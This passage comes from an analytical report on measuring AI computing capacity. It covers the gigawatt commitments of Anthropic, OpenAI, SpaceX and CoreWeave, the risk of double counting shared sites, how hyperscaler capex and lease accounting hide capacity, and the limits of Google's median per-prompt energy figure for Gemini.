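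- The prospectus later put commitments that Anthropic largely cannot back out of at $895.4 billion through 2045, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource*.

The individual amounts aren't directly comparable either, because they can be minimums or maximums. Anthropic owes Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing. Its agreement with SpaceX is worth up to $120.5 billion, but either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after the initial periods end in early 2027.

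Anthropic's computing expenses are a better guide to what it uses than its deals are, because it records the expenses as capacity becomes available. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, 3.8 times as much as a year earlier. At that rate, it would spend about $18 billion a year. Its five deals with the largest stated amounts would together cost an estimated $103 billion a year on average once delivered, nearly six times as much.

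Converting these dollar figures into gigawatts is risky because prices vary so much. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity across the two Colossus sites, according to SpaceX's prospectus, as quoted by Willison (2026). CoreWeave's revenue in the September quarter works out at about $9 billion a year per gigawatt of active power. At that price, Anthropic's $15 billion a year would rent about 1.6 GW, which is more than SpaceX had installed in total at the end of June, so Anthropic was evidently paying much more per gigawatt than CoreWeave's average customer.

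The gigawatt figures for Anthropic come from other sources. *OpenAI's Latest Thing It's Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad*, by Tangermann, puts Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW in 2025. An Indian Express article cites two people with knowledge of the company's plans, who said it would have more than 3.5 GW in 2026 and aimed to double that in 2027. An internal OpenAI memo obtained by Bloomberg put Anthropic's plans at 7–8 GW by the end of 2027. OpenAI had a motive to understate its rival's plans, but its range is consistent with the Indian Express account.

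Anthropic's announced agreements are much larger. The 5 GW from Amazon and about 3.5 GW of extra capacity on Google's TPUs together come to as much as 8.5 GW. Some announcements include a date. For example, Anthropic expected an October 2025 deal for up to a million TPUs to bring "well over a gigawatt" online in 2026, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic inks multibillion-dollar deal with Google for AI chips* (2025).

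Suppliers' filings can provide some of the missing capacity figures. TeraWulf, a data-centre landlord, recorded a 20-year lease of roughly 401 MW in Kentucky, for delivery across 2027 and 2028. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, lists this lease among Anthropic's commitments. However, a CoreWeave contract with Anthropic, reported at $6.8 billion, appears in a CoreWeave press release but not in the company's securities filings.

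### OpenAI

In April 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of 10 GW of AI computing capacity in the United States, originally set for 2029. The 10 GW consists of signed contracts, according to the summary of Bloomberg's reporting in Vedomosti's *OpenAI опередила график по наращиванию вычислительных мощностей для ИИ* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reports that OpenAI had signed for 3 GW of it in the previous 90 days, including 2 GW from Amazon. The Amazon capacity only starts to ramp up in 2027, so at least a fifth of the 10 GW was not yet running when OpenAI made the announcement.

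Tangermann puts OpenAI's capacity in 2025 at 1.9 GW, less than a fifth of the contracted amount. The memo also contained a plan for 30 GW by 2030, which would require growth of about 74% a year for five years. Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* that in August 2026 OpenAI leased a 10 GW campus, equal to the whole April total, from SB Energy, a SoftBank company.

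Companies can also scale back their plans. The Decoder reports that around the time of the April announcement, OpenAI had turned down an expansion of its Texas site, paused a project in the United Kingdom and dropped one in Norway.

The table separates capacity that the four companies had from capacity they had contracted for, expected or planned.

| Company | Operating or in use | Contracted, expected or planned |
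|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | More than 1.7 GW (September 2026) | More than 4.6 GW contracted, including active power |
| SpaceX | 1.7 GW (September 2026) | About 3 GW by the end of 2026; another 10 GW in 2027 |
| Anthropic | 1.4 GW (2025) | More than 3.5 GW in 2026; about double that in 2027 |
| OpenAI | 1.9 GW (2025) | 10 GW contracted in the US by April 2026; 30 GW by 2030 |

The rows should not be added together, even for a single date. CoreWeave supplies both OpenAI and Anthropic, and SpaceX supplies Anthropic.

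### Counting the same site three times

The Abilene data centre in Texas is the first site of OpenAI's Stargate programme. Crusoe developed it and obtained a permit for a 360 MW power plant there, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Oracle runs the site for OpenAI. Crusoe can count the site among its developments, Oracle in the capacity it has delivered to customers, and OpenAI in its own computing capacity. Adding the three companies' figures together would count the site three times, turning Epoch AI's estimate of 824 MW of IT power into almost 2.5 GW.

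| Method | Crusoe | Oracle | OpenAI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add up all three companies | 824 MW | 824 MW | 824 MW | 2,472 MW |
| Count by owner of the chips | 0 | 824 MW | 0 | 824 MW |
| Count by user | 0 | 0 | 824 MW | 824 MW |

Capacity should be counted by owner or by user, never both. The owner should be whoever owns the chips, since the building often belongs to someone else. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* page lists Oracle as the owner of the chips at that site, which is still under construction, and OpenAI as their user. The two companies agreed to develop 4.5 GW together across several US sites, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers*, so each could announce the same capacity in full.

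Counting capacity by owner suits an estimate of the world's total, because every chip has an owner even when nobody discloses who rents it. Counting by user suits a forecast of what one developer can train, but it needs information that companies often withhold. For example, SpaceX's 1.7 GW includes capacity at Colossus that Anthropic rents, and Anthropic's 3.5 GW presumably includes it too, so adding the figures to get 5.2 GW would count that capacity twice. SpaceX's prospectus gives the contract terms in dollars, so an outsider cannot simply subtract the overlap. Counting by owner avoids the problem by assigning all 1.7 GW to SpaceX.

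Ownership is not always obvious either. Cape Fear Advisors describes a financing vehicle that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic, with about $35 billion of debt, $29 billion of it guaranteed by Broadcom. The details are spread across four other companies' filings. A researcher could count those chips under either the vehicle or Anthropic, as long as they treat every similar lease the same way and exclude the chips from Google's total.

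### Disclosure about single models

Few developers report how much computing went into each model. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard by researchers at Stanford and other universities, found that 9 of the 13 companies it scored named their computing provider. Only IBM and Writer, which makes AI tools for businesses, reported the amount of computation in the final training run, and neither is among the largest users of AI computing.

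Anthropic names Amazon, Google, Microsoft and several smaller suppliers in its filing, but the list is of limited use because readers cannot tell how many chips Anthropic uses from each.

Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues found in *Misinformation by Omission* (2025) that direct reporting of energy use or emissions for notable AI models rose until 2022, then declined as developers released more commercial, closed models. They did not measure disclosure of chips or power capacity. But training energy is one of the inputs outsiders can use to estimate how much computation a model required, so less reporting of it makes those estimates harder.

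Even if a company disclosed the training computation for every model, this would not reveal its computing capacity, because training computation is a total number of operations and capacity is the number of operations the company's chips can perform each second. For example, if a model took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train and the chips ran at 40% of the H100's maximum 8-bit speed, about 81,000 H100-equivalents could have done the work in 90 days, or 162,000 in 45 days. To estimate the number of chips, readers would also need to know the length of the run and the utilisation rate.

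Even then, the result would cover only the chips used for that run. The company may be training other models, running experiments and answering users' requests at the same time. (A figure for energy per prompt is similarly limited, because it doesn't include the number of prompts.) Anthropic treats its computing as a single shared resource for all this work. Tom's Hardware estimates that serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, and that training, research and internal use took at least 66%. The final training runs of released models are only part of that 66%. Adding them up would miss the experiments and any models Anthropic never released, and would count the same chips again each time Anthropic used them to train another model.

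## What the financial accounts show

Companies listed in the United States have to publish financial accounts, but they can choose whether to disclose their power capacity in gigawatts. The accounts give monetary amounts, not quantities of equipment, for what a company has bought, rented or promised to pay for. Different lines cover data centres at different stages, and they usually don't separate AI from everything else.

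### The main accounting lines

The table uses Microsoft as an example. The figures come from its annual report for the year to June 2026, except for capex and contracted revenue, which come from its October results.

| Accounting line | Microsoft's figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Capex | $45.2 billion (September 2026 quarter) | Property and equipment acquired, plus finance leases that began |
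| Finance lease liabilities | $66.6 billion (June 2026) | Payments owed on leases that resemble purchases |
| Operating lease liabilities | $21.9 billion (June 2026) | Payments owed on ordinary rentals |
| Leases not yet begun | $329.1 billion (June 2026) | Future rent, mainly for data centres Microsoft cannot use yet |
| Purchase commitments | $194.1 billion (June 2026) | Open orders and other binding contracts, mainly for data centres |
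| Construction commitments | $34.6 billion (June 2026) | Building work, mainly on data centres |
| Depreciation | $34.3 billion (year to June 2026) | One year's share of the cost of existing assets |
| Contracted future revenue | $677 billion (September 2026) | Sales that business customers have committed to |

A finance lease is close to buying an asset on credit, while an operating lease is ordinary renting. Under US accounting rules, a lease that meets any one of five tests is a finance lease. One test is whether the lease covers most of the asset's remaining life, which companies commonly take to mean at least 75%. Both kinds go on the balance sheet when the tenant gains the right to use the asset. Until then, the future rent appears only in the notes to the accounts.

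Purchase commitments are the best guide to the coming year. About 87% of Microsoft's commitments, or $169 billion, fall due by June 2027, compared with 7% of its lease payments. But the commitments include take-or-pay contracts, under which Microsoft pays whether or not it uses what it has ordered, and the company does not separate chips from other purchases.

Depreciation spreads the cost of an asset over the years the company expects to use it, so it lags behind spending. Microsoft's depreciation rose 56% in fiscal 2026. The closest measure of installed computers in the accounts is the original cost of the servers, network equipment and software that Microsoft holds, although this includes ordinary servers and also rises when prices do. That cost reached $215.9 billion in June 2026, up 63% in a year, while the cost of buildings rose by about a third.

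### Microsoft's September 2026 quarter

On the October call, chief financial officer Amy Hood said that roughly three quarters of the $45.2 billion of capex went to short-lived assets, primarily CPUs (ordinary processors) and GPUs, according to *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). The calculation is short:

- short-lived assets: $45.2 billion × 0.75 = about $34 billion;
- long-lived assets, such as land and buildings: about $11 billion.

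The $34 billion is an upper limit on the AI chips in Microsoft's capex for the quarter, because it also includes ordinary processors, memory and storage. If those made up a quarter of the total, about $25 billion would be left for accelerators, but Microsoft publishes nothing that would confirm or rule out that share. The limit is also approximate, since "roughly three-quarters" could mean anything from 70% to 80%, or $32–36 billion.

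Higher spending can also reflect higher component prices rather than more computers. Hood said spending on short-lived assets included higher memory and storage costs. She expected capital spending to accelerate in the first half of 2027, and listed CPUs before GPUs among the reasons.

The ceiling covers only accelerators counted in Microsoft's capex, so it leaves out any that the company rents under operating leases or service contracts. Capex must include some rented capacity, though. Hood blamed late deliveries from outside suppliers for the lower-than-expected capex, and those delays would not have affected the total unless some of the suppliers' contracts were finance leases.

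Some spending on equipment is also recorded outside capital expenditure at first. In fiscal 2026, Microsoft's cash spending on "other investing", which it lists separately from additions to property and equipment, rose by $22.2 billion, primarily to facilitate the purchase of components. The cost of these components presumably enters capital expenditure later, as part of finished servers.

Cash payments also differ from capex in timing. Microsoft paid $39.4 billion in cash for property and equipment in the September quarter. Its capex, excluding $7.4 billion of finance leases, was $37.8 billion, so it paid $1.6 billion more than it added, probably to settle earlier bills. At the end of June, it owed suppliers $26.7 billion for property and equipment, up from $6.9 billion a year earlier. A forecast based on cash payments alone would therefore have missed almost $20 billion of growth in fiscal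 2026.

### Comparing capex across companies

*Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) reports that in late October Microsoft expected capital expenditure of about $170 billion in calendar 2026, and Meta expected up to $145 billion. It puts the combined total for Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta at more than $700 billion, mostly for data centres. That leaves at least $385 billion for Amazon and Alphabet.

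These totals give a fair idea of the scale of spending, but they can't be used to rank the companies by how much computing they are adding, partly because their financial years differ. Microsoft's ends in June and Oracle's in May, while the other three use the calendar year. Microsoft's fiscal 2027 shares only six months with calendar 2026. ServerNews described the $170 billion as a forecast for fiscal 2027, but Hood gave it for the calendar year.

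Companies also count leases differently in capex. Microsoft includes the full value of a finance lease when the lease begins, even if the payments run for 15 years. Meta includes only the principal it repays in each period. Finance leases made up 16% of Microsoft's capex in the September quarter, so this difference alone can change how companies rank by capex.

Oracle subtracts customers' prepayments from its equipment spending, so its net figure understates how much equipment it bought. If it bought $10 billion of equipment and customers had paid $3 billion in advance, the net figure would be $7 billion. Amazon's total overstates its spending on computing because it includes warehouses and other assets of its retail business.

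Comparing one company's figures over time is therefore safer than comparing companies with each other, provided the company's definitions stay the same. Microsoft changed its definitions in July 2026.

### How leasing moves capacity out of capex

Two companies can add identical data centres and report very different capex. The table compares four arrangements for 1 GW of IT load, using Epoch AI's cost model of $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for the site.

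| Arrangement | Reported capex |
|---|---|
| Build the site and buy the servers | $38 billion |
| Take the site on a finance lease, counted in full, and buy the servers | About $38 billion |
| Take the site on an operating lease and buy the servers | $26 billion |
| Rent both the site and the servers under operating leases | $0 |

In the last two cases, the landlord or the specialised AI cloud firm normally records the missing capex, so a worldwide total that included every such firm could still be right. A total for the hyperscalers alone would be too low. If they leased more of their new sites, the gap would widen and capacity would appear to grow more slowly than it did.

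Signed leases suggest that much more of this capacity is coming. The Moody's report *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026) counted $969 billion of future lease payments in the five hyperscalers' filings to the end of 2025. Of that, $662 billion was for leases that had not begun, up from $231 billion a year earlier. These figures are undiscounted, so a dollar due in 2040 counts as much as a dollar due now.

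Microsoft's total for leases not yet begun rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025, according to an earlier filing, to $329.1 billion in June 2026. BTW Media cautions that the $236 billion difference is not the value of new contracts, because leases leave the total when they begin and Microsoft can revise or cancel others. New contracts were probably worth more, around $265 billion or higher, because leases with a present value of about $29 billion began during fiscal 2026, unless much of the rise came from revisions to existing contracts.

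The leases start between fiscal 2027 and fiscal 2033 and run for one to 20 years. Some depend on conditions that the parties have yet to meet. Microsoft gives no annual schedule, list of sites or power capacity for the leases. The total therefore shows that a large expansion is under way, but not when the new capacity will be available.

### Converting leases into megawatts

CoreWeave's accounts for 2025 come closer to linking rent with power. At the end of the year, it had $38.5 billion of leases that had not yet begun, mainly for data centres and offices, with terms of five to 17 years.

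The $38.5 billion total excludes leases covering 771 MW of power. Of this, 393 MW is at a site due in phases in 2026 and 2027. CoreWeave left this site out because the rent depends on what the landlord spends on construction, but expects to pay between $13.5 billion and $14.4 billion over 16 years. The other 378 MW is covered by a group of leases for delivery between 2026 and 2028.

The 393 MW site gives a price per megawatt:

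**$13.5–14.4 billion ÷ 393 MW = $34–37 million per MW over 16 years, or about $2.2 million per MW each year**

At that price, $38.5 billion would cover about 1.1 GW on 16-year leases, or 1.4–1.5 GW if the average term were 12 years. Adding the excluded 771 MW gives 1.8–2.3 GW. The estimate is about right, since CoreWeave's contracted power exceeded its active power by 2.3 GW in September 2025, three months before the date of these accounts.

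The same method is much less reliable for Microsoft. Its $329.1 billion in lease commitments would cover 9–10 GW at CoreWeave's price and a 16-year term, or roughly a third of the 26 GW that Bloomberg reported Microsoft planned to add by 2032. Microsoft has a far stronger credit rating than CoreWeave and probably pays lower rent, which would raise the estimate. If some of the leases include servers as well as buildings, the estimate could fall by more than half. The calculation is useful mainly for showing that the commitments represent gigawatts rather than hundreds of megawatts.

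### Renewals, guarantees and Meta's Louisiana site

Even a company's total lease commitments can understate what it expects to use. Data-centre leases in the United States have usually run for 10 to 15 years, but Moody's found that AI was leading to shorter terms with options to renew. A tenant includes the renewal period in its liability only if it is "reasonably certain" to renew, which Moody's interprets as a probability above 70%.

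Companies can fairly argue that they are not that certain they will renew a lease. They may not take control of the site for two or three years, and the computers inside last four to six years, so renewing also means deciding whether to buy another generation of hardware.

Landlords and their lenders still want assurance that they will recover the cost of a specialised building, so the tenant often gives them a residual value guarantee. This is a promise to make up the difference if the tenant leaves and the building is worth less than an agreed amount. Under US rules, the tenant records a liability for the guarantee only when a payment becomes "probable". If renewal is likely but not reasonably certain, the tenant does not have to record either the extra rent or the guarantee as a liability, although it will probably end up paying one or the other.

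Meta's data centre in Louisiana combines these features. A separate company, which Meta part-owns, is financing and building the site, and Meta will rent it from 2029. Moody's quotes the terms from Meta's filings:

- the initial leases last four years and commit Meta to about $12.3 billion;
- options to renew extend the total to as much as 20 years;
- the guarantee covers the first 16 years, with a threshold that starts at about $28 billion and falls over time.

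The initial rent is about $3.1 billion a year. If Meta stayed for 20 years at the same rent, it would pay about $62 billion, five times the disclosed commitment. If it left after four years, and the buildings were worth $15 billion against a guarantee threshold of, say, $25 billion, it would owe the $10 billion difference. At the end of 2025 Meta had recorded no liability for the guarantee because it judged that a payment was not probable.

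Estimates of computing capacity based on Meta's capex need to account for the construction cost, which does not appear there in the usual way, although servers that Meta buys for the site will. Under Epoch AI's cost model, about a third of the site's cost would be missing from Meta's capex, even though Meta could use all of the site's computing capacity. The accounts also do not include the buildings' power capacity.

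Moody's analyzes debt rather than computing, and it says it may add likely payments of this kind to its own measure of a company's debt. Its analysis does not show that the companies broke any rules. Meta disclosed the lease, the renewal options and the guarantee in its notes, so readers can find the arrangement if they look beyond the balance sheet.

### Asset lives

A company's reported costs also depend on how long it estimates each asset will last, so a new estimate can change those costs even if its computing capacity stays the same. Annual depreciation on a $10 billion building is $667 million over 15 years, but $400 million over 25. Microsoft assumes its servers last two to six years. Depreciation on the $34 billion of short-lived assets from the September quarter would be about $5.7 billion a year over six years and $8.5 billion over four.

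Microsoft announced on its 29 July 2026 earnings call that it was extending the useful lives of its data centres and office buildings from 15 years to 25, effective 1 July, the start of fiscal 2027. ServerNews dated the announcement to the October call, but Microsoft's transcript confirms the July date. The annual report, also from July, still gives 15 years as the upper limit for buildings because it covers the year before the change.

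Microsoft based the new figure on its operating history and expected use of the buildings. ServerNews contrasts it with research from the Uptime Institute, a data-centre advisory organisation, which in 2024 put the typical life at 10 to 15 years. The two figures may not conflict, since a building can outlast its original cooling and electrical systems.

Microsoft expected only a minimal benefit to operating income in fiscal 2027. The effect on capex was much larger because a building's estimated life helps determine how its lease is classified. Under the common 75% rule, a lease that covers at least 75% of the building's remaining life is a finance lease. That threshold is about 11 years for a building with a 15-year life and nearly 19 years for one with a 25-year life. A new 15-year lease can therefore now be an operating lease, which Microsoft leaves out of capex, unless it meets one of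 the other tests for a finance lease.

The forecast for calendar 2026 fell twice as a result of two unrelated changes:

| Date | Capex forecast for 2026 | Reason for change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | About $190 billion | |
| July 2026 | About $175 billion | More leases classed as operating leases |
| October 2026 | About $170 billion | Late deliveries from outside suppliers |

Microsoft's figure fell by $20 billion between April and October. About $15 billion of that was reclassification, and Hood said in July that the company's investment expectations were otherwise unchanged. The other $5 billion was for capacity that would arrive later than planned.

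The change could also explain the entire rise in the share of capex going to short-lived assets such as chips, from roughly two thirds in the June quarter to three quarters in the September quarter. If half of the $15 billion reclassification fell in the September quarter, capex under the old method would have been about $52.7 billion, and short-lived assets would have made up 64% of it.

The dollar amount of short-lived spending is more informative than its share because the new building lives do not directly affect the amount. Short-lived spending rose from about $27 billion to $34 billion between the two quarters, or roughly 25%, partly because of higher component prices.

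### Contracted future revenue

Companies report contracted revenue for services they have not yet delivered as "remaining performance obligations". Microsoft's commercial total was $677 billion at the end of September 2026, up 73% in a year, according to its *FY27 Q1* results release. The company expected to deliver roughly 30% of that, or about $200 billion, within 12 months.

This total measures demand rather than capacity, and much of the demand is for software such as Office. It also depends heavily on OpenAI. Microsoft said the June total had grown 84% in a year, but only 25% excluding OpenAI. On its July and October calls, the company said demand still exceeded supply.

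One company's future revenue is often another company's spending commitment. Herrera reports that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing between November 2026 and May 2033. Microsoft can count the contract as future revenue while Anthropic lists it as an obligation, so adding up the companies' figures would count the same contract twice, as also happens with gigawatts.

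### Microsoft's new segments

Listed companies also divide their results into segments, which group related businesses. Microsoft announced on 2 September 2026 that it would move from three segments to two, according to TNW's *Microsoft finally puts a dollar figure on Azure* (2026). The October results were the first under the new structure.

"Agents and Infra" combines Azure with Microsoft 365 cloud products, business software licences and AI products, and had revenue of $76.8 billion in the September quarter. "Devices and Consumer" covers Windows licences for PC makers, Xbox, search and advertising, and had revenue of $15.5 billion in the same quarter.

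Microsoft also began regularly reporting Azure's revenue in dollars. It was $33.2 billion in the September quarter, or 36% of the company's total, according to ServerNews. Microsoft narrowed its definition of Azure by moving out GitHub's cloud services, other developer services, Security Copilot and healthcare products, according to eWeek's *Microsoft to Report Azure Revenue Quarterly, but Margins Remain Undisclosed* (2026). It restated Azure's fiscal 2026 revenue under the new definition at $101.9 billion, so later figures can be compared with that year's.

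The new Azure figure is limited more closely to computing and related services that customers pay for as they use them. But it still does not show AI separately, because it combines accelerators with ordinary servers, storage and databases. Microsoft had already stopped publishing AI's contribution to Azure's growth by October 2025, as Directions on Microsoft (2025) noted.

Azure is now only slightly easier to compare with its rivals. Its sales in the June quarter were $29.4 billion, compared with $42.2 billion for Amazon's cloud business and $24.8 billion for Google's, according to figures from TNW and The Star's *Microsoft reveals Azure cloud sales in reporting shift* (2026). Google's figure includes its office software, Workspace, while Azure's excludes Microsoft's equivalent.

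Azure's costs are harder to estimate under Microsoft's new reporting segments. Azure made up about three quarters of revenue in the old Intelligent Cloud segment in the June quarter, so that segment's costs roughly indicated the cost of running the cloud. They rose 44% in fiscal 2026, to $57.9 billion. Azure accounts for only 43% of revenue in the new segment, and the rest is largely software with very different costs. eWeek notes that Microsoft publishes no profit margin for Azure alone.

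Microsoft's segment results do not show which business uses the chips, because the company does not assign assets to segments and says it is impracticable to identify how much depreciation each one bears. It divides much of the cost of AI infrastructure and training among the segments according to their gross margins, not their use of computing. It records the cost of training its own models under research and development, along with salaries. A new accounting standard will require more detail on depreciation within each type of expense, starting with Microsoft's annual report for fiscal 2028, but will not require the company to separate accelerators from other equipment.

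The most specific AI figure in Microsoft's accounts is its revenue from OpenAI, which related-party rules require it to disclose because it owns about a quarter of the company. That revenue was $24.1 billion in fiscal 2026, about 7% of Microsoft's total. On the October call, Goldman Sachs analyst Gabriela Borges put OpenAI's share of Microsoft's revenue at 11% for the September quarter, which would be about $10 billion.

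Nearly all of that revenue comes from an AI developer, but not all of it is payment for computing. The annual figure includes OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft, and Microsoft does not disclose their size. The $24.1 billion is therefore an upper limit on what OpenAI paid for computing that year. The figure also excludes the accelerators that Microsoft uses for its own products and those it rents to other customers.

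## Separating AI from general cloud computing

Most hyperscaler disclosures combine AI and ordinary cloud computing. To find the AI share, an outsider has to decide which chips, buildings, tasks or sales count as AI, because no accounting rule defines this.

### Why AI has no clear boundary

Accelerators need storage and network equipment, as well as ordinary processors and memory to prepare their data. When Google measured the electricity used to answer text prompts to Gemini, its AI assistant, it found that processors and memory used 0.06 watt-hours (Wh) for every 0.14 Wh that accelerators used.

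Internet companies also use accelerators for work that has little to do with chatbots, such as choosing adverts, ordering search results and recommending videos. These systems use machine learning too, and many are older than today's language models. Whether to count them in an AI total depends on what the total is for.

Companies also use the same buildings and chips for different purposes, and move them between purposes as needed. In October 2025, Nadella said Microsoft was building "a very fungible fleet", with data centres for the main training of models, later rounds of training and other work, according to CRN. On the same call, Hood said the quarter's spending on CPUs and GPUs supported Azure customers, Microsoft's own applications and research by its product teams, Foley reported. The same category included replacements for worn-out servers and network equipment.

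Changes in software could make it harder to separate AI from general computing by hardware type. Jay Dietrich of the Uptime Institute told Latitude Media in 2024 that the institute expected larger models to eventually run on standard CPU systems as well. A count of accelerators would then miss a growing share of AI computing.

### Four rules applied to 10 TWh

There are four practical ways to draw the line.

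| Rule | What counts as AI | What it wrongly includes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip type | Electricity used by accelerators | Advert and search ranking, if the aim is to measure generative AI | Processors, storage and networks that support AI |
| Building | All electricity at sites built for AI | Ordinary servers at those sites | AI work in mixed buildings |
| Workload | Electricity used for AI tasks on any equipment | Depends on which tasks count as AI | Shared equipment that the company cannot trace to a task |
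| Revenue | A share of electricity equal to AI's share of sales | Too much electricity for expensive services that use little | Free products, research and training |

The table shows how an invented company's data centres use 10 TWh of electricity a year, with cooling and losses spread proportionally across the uses. "Generative AI" here means building and running models that produce text, images or code.

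| Use | AI buildings | Other buildings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators for generative AI | 1.6 TWh | 0.4 TWh | 2.0 TWh |
| Ordinary equipment supporting generative AI | 0.6 TWh | 0.6 TWh | 1.2 TWh |
| Accelerators for advert and search ranking | 0 | 1.0 TWh | 1.0 TWh |
| Ordinary equipment supporting that ranking | 0 | 0.6 TWh | 0.6 TWh |
| All other computing | 0.3 TWh | 4.9 TWh | 5.2 TWh |
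| Total | 2.5 TWh | 7.5 TWh | 10.0 TWh |

Suppose also that AI products bring in 15% of the company's revenue. Its AI share then ranges from 15% to 48%:

| Rule | Electricity counted as AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.5 TWh | 15% |
| Building | 2.5 TWh | 25% |
| Chip type | 3.0 TWh | 30% |
| Workload, generative AI only | 3.2 TWh | 32% |
| Workload, including advert and search ranking | 4.8 TWh | 48% |

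Counting by chip type and counting generative-AI workloads give similar totals only by coincidence. The chip count includes 1.0 TWh used for ranking and leaves out 1.2 TWh used by supporting equipment, so the two errors nearly cancel out. They would not cancel out at a company with a larger advertising business, because ranking would use more electricity there.

The results can also diverge over time. If the company switched half of its ranking accelerators and their supporting equipment to training a language model, the generative-AI share would rise from 32% to 40%, while the chip-type share would stay at 30%. If it moved 0.4 TWh of accelerators from mixed buildings into AI buildings, the building share would rise from 25% to 29% without any new computing. A company that changed its rule between reports could report much faster or slower growth than it actually had.

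Chip type is the most useful rule for forecasting computing power, because accelerators that rank adverts today may be available for other AI work later. However, the 1.7 kW per accelerator used earlier includes a share of the server and the network, so dividing accelerator-only electricity by it undercounts the chips. In the example, using 3.0 TWh instead of 4.8 TWh would lower the count by 38%. The true error is somewhat smaller, because the 4.8 TWh includes separate storage and processor servers that the 1.7 kW does not cover.

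Revenue is the weakest basis because prices vary much more than electricity use. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a framework for businesses reporting the emissions of the AI services they buy, considers a company that spends $100,000 a year on a leading model. Multiplying the spending by average emissions per dollar gives 13.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Working from the amount of text processed gives 3.7–5.4 tonnes, and using the provider's figures gives 3.2–4.5 tonnes. The spending-based estimate is too high here because the model is expensive relative to the electricity it uses, but it could be too low for a service that its provider subsidises.

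### How Google measured a Gemini prompt

Only the company itself can apply the workload rule properly, since it needs records of what each machine was doing. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, did this for one Google product. They measured the electricity used to answer text prompts in the Gemini app, in five steps:

1. List every model behind the app, including supporting models that classify, score and route prompts.
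2. Match the models to the machines that run them, and measure the power drawn by each machine's accelerators and by its host (processors and memory).
3. Record how long each machine is assigned to a model and how much of that time it is idle.
4. Multiply by the site's PUE to add cooling and electrical losses.
5. Divide by the number of prompts over the same period, which is at least a day.

As a formula, with the energy added up over every machine and hour:

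**energy per prompt = sum of (machine power × assigned time × PUE) ÷ number of prompts**

For May 2025 this gave a median of 0.24 Wh, less than a television uses in nine seconds.

| Component | Energy per median prompt |
|---|---|
| Active accelerators | 0.14 Wh |
| Active processors and memory | 0.06 Wh |
| Idle machines kept ready for surges and failures | 0.02 Wh |
| Cooling and electrical losses | 0.02 Wh |
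| Total | 0.24 Wh |

The accelerators account for 58% of the total. Counting only the accelerators in the most efficient tenth of data centres gives 0.10 Wh. Elsworth and colleagues calculated this figure to match the method of earlier benchmark studies, which typically measured little besides active chips. Most of the difference from the total comes from leaving out other equipment, and the rest comes from the choice of data centres.

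These measurements also provide a check on the multipliers that Epoch AI uses to estimate a site's power from that of its chips. At Google, the accelerators and their host together use 1.43 times as much energy as the accelerators alone, close to Epoch's 1.53 for Nvidia servers. Google's overall factor is about 1.7, against Epoch's 2.44, mainly because Google's sites use less energy for cooling and the study treats networking inside the data centre as negligible. Google's figures describe average use, while Epoch's are for sizing a site at full load.

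Google's study of the energy used by Gemini prompts leaves out training, data storage, networks outside the data centre and users' own devices. It also covers only text, not image or video generation, as Axios' *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts* (2025) pointed out.

### Why the median gives no total

The median energy per prompt that Google reports is the average for one model, not the energy of an individual prompt. Google calculates the average energy per prompt for each model, orders prompts from lowest to highest by their model's average, and publishes the average for the model that answered the middle prompt.

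Suppose an assistant receives 100 prompts. A small model answers 60 of them at 0.24 Wh each, a medium model answers 30 at 0.5 Wh each, and a large reasoning model answers 10 at 5 Wh each. The median is 0.24 Wh because the small model answers more than half of the prompts. But the total is 79.4 Wh, an average of 0.79 Wh per prompt. Multiplying the median by 100 gives 24 Wh, less than a third of the total.

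The median can also change abruptly. If the small model answered 49 of 100 prompts and the medium one 41, the median would double to 0.5 Wh, although the total would rise by less than 4%. This affects how to interpret the study's finding that energy per median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, which implies a starting figure of about 8 Wh. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a 23-fold reduction to model improvements and a further 1.4-fold to better use of machines. Their breakdown does not show how much of the 23-fold reduction came from the median prompt moving to a smaller model.

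The study does not give the number of prompts, which Google needed to calculate energy per prompt. At the median of 0.24 Wh each, a billion prompts a day would draw an average of 10 MW, and ten billion would draw 100 MW. Knowing the number of prompts would not be enough to calculate the app's electricity use, because that also requires the mean energy per prompt, not the median. A total for all of Google's AI would also have to include training and every other AI product.

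Elsworth and colleagues defend using the median because a few prompts use a disproportionate amount of energy, making the average a poor guide to typical use. That is reasonable for a user who wants to know the impact of one question, but those few energy-intensive prompts matter most for estimating capacity.

Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, modelled AI use at Australian universities to estimate how large the error from using typical-query figures could be. They drew requests from six classes, ranging from general chat to deep problem solving. The most energy-intensive 10% of requests used about 60% of the electricity. Multiplying a typical per-query figure by the number of prompts users typed underestimated total electricity use by a factor of about 3.4 for 2026, and about 15 in a heavy-use scenario for 2030.

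Part of that error comes from agents, which can turn one visible prompt into many calls to a model. The error sizes depend on an illustrative mix of tasks rather than measured traffic, so the factor of 3.4 isn't a reliable estimate for Gemini. The direction of the errors is much more certain, because Google's own data are skewed in the same way.

### Criticism of the study and later changes

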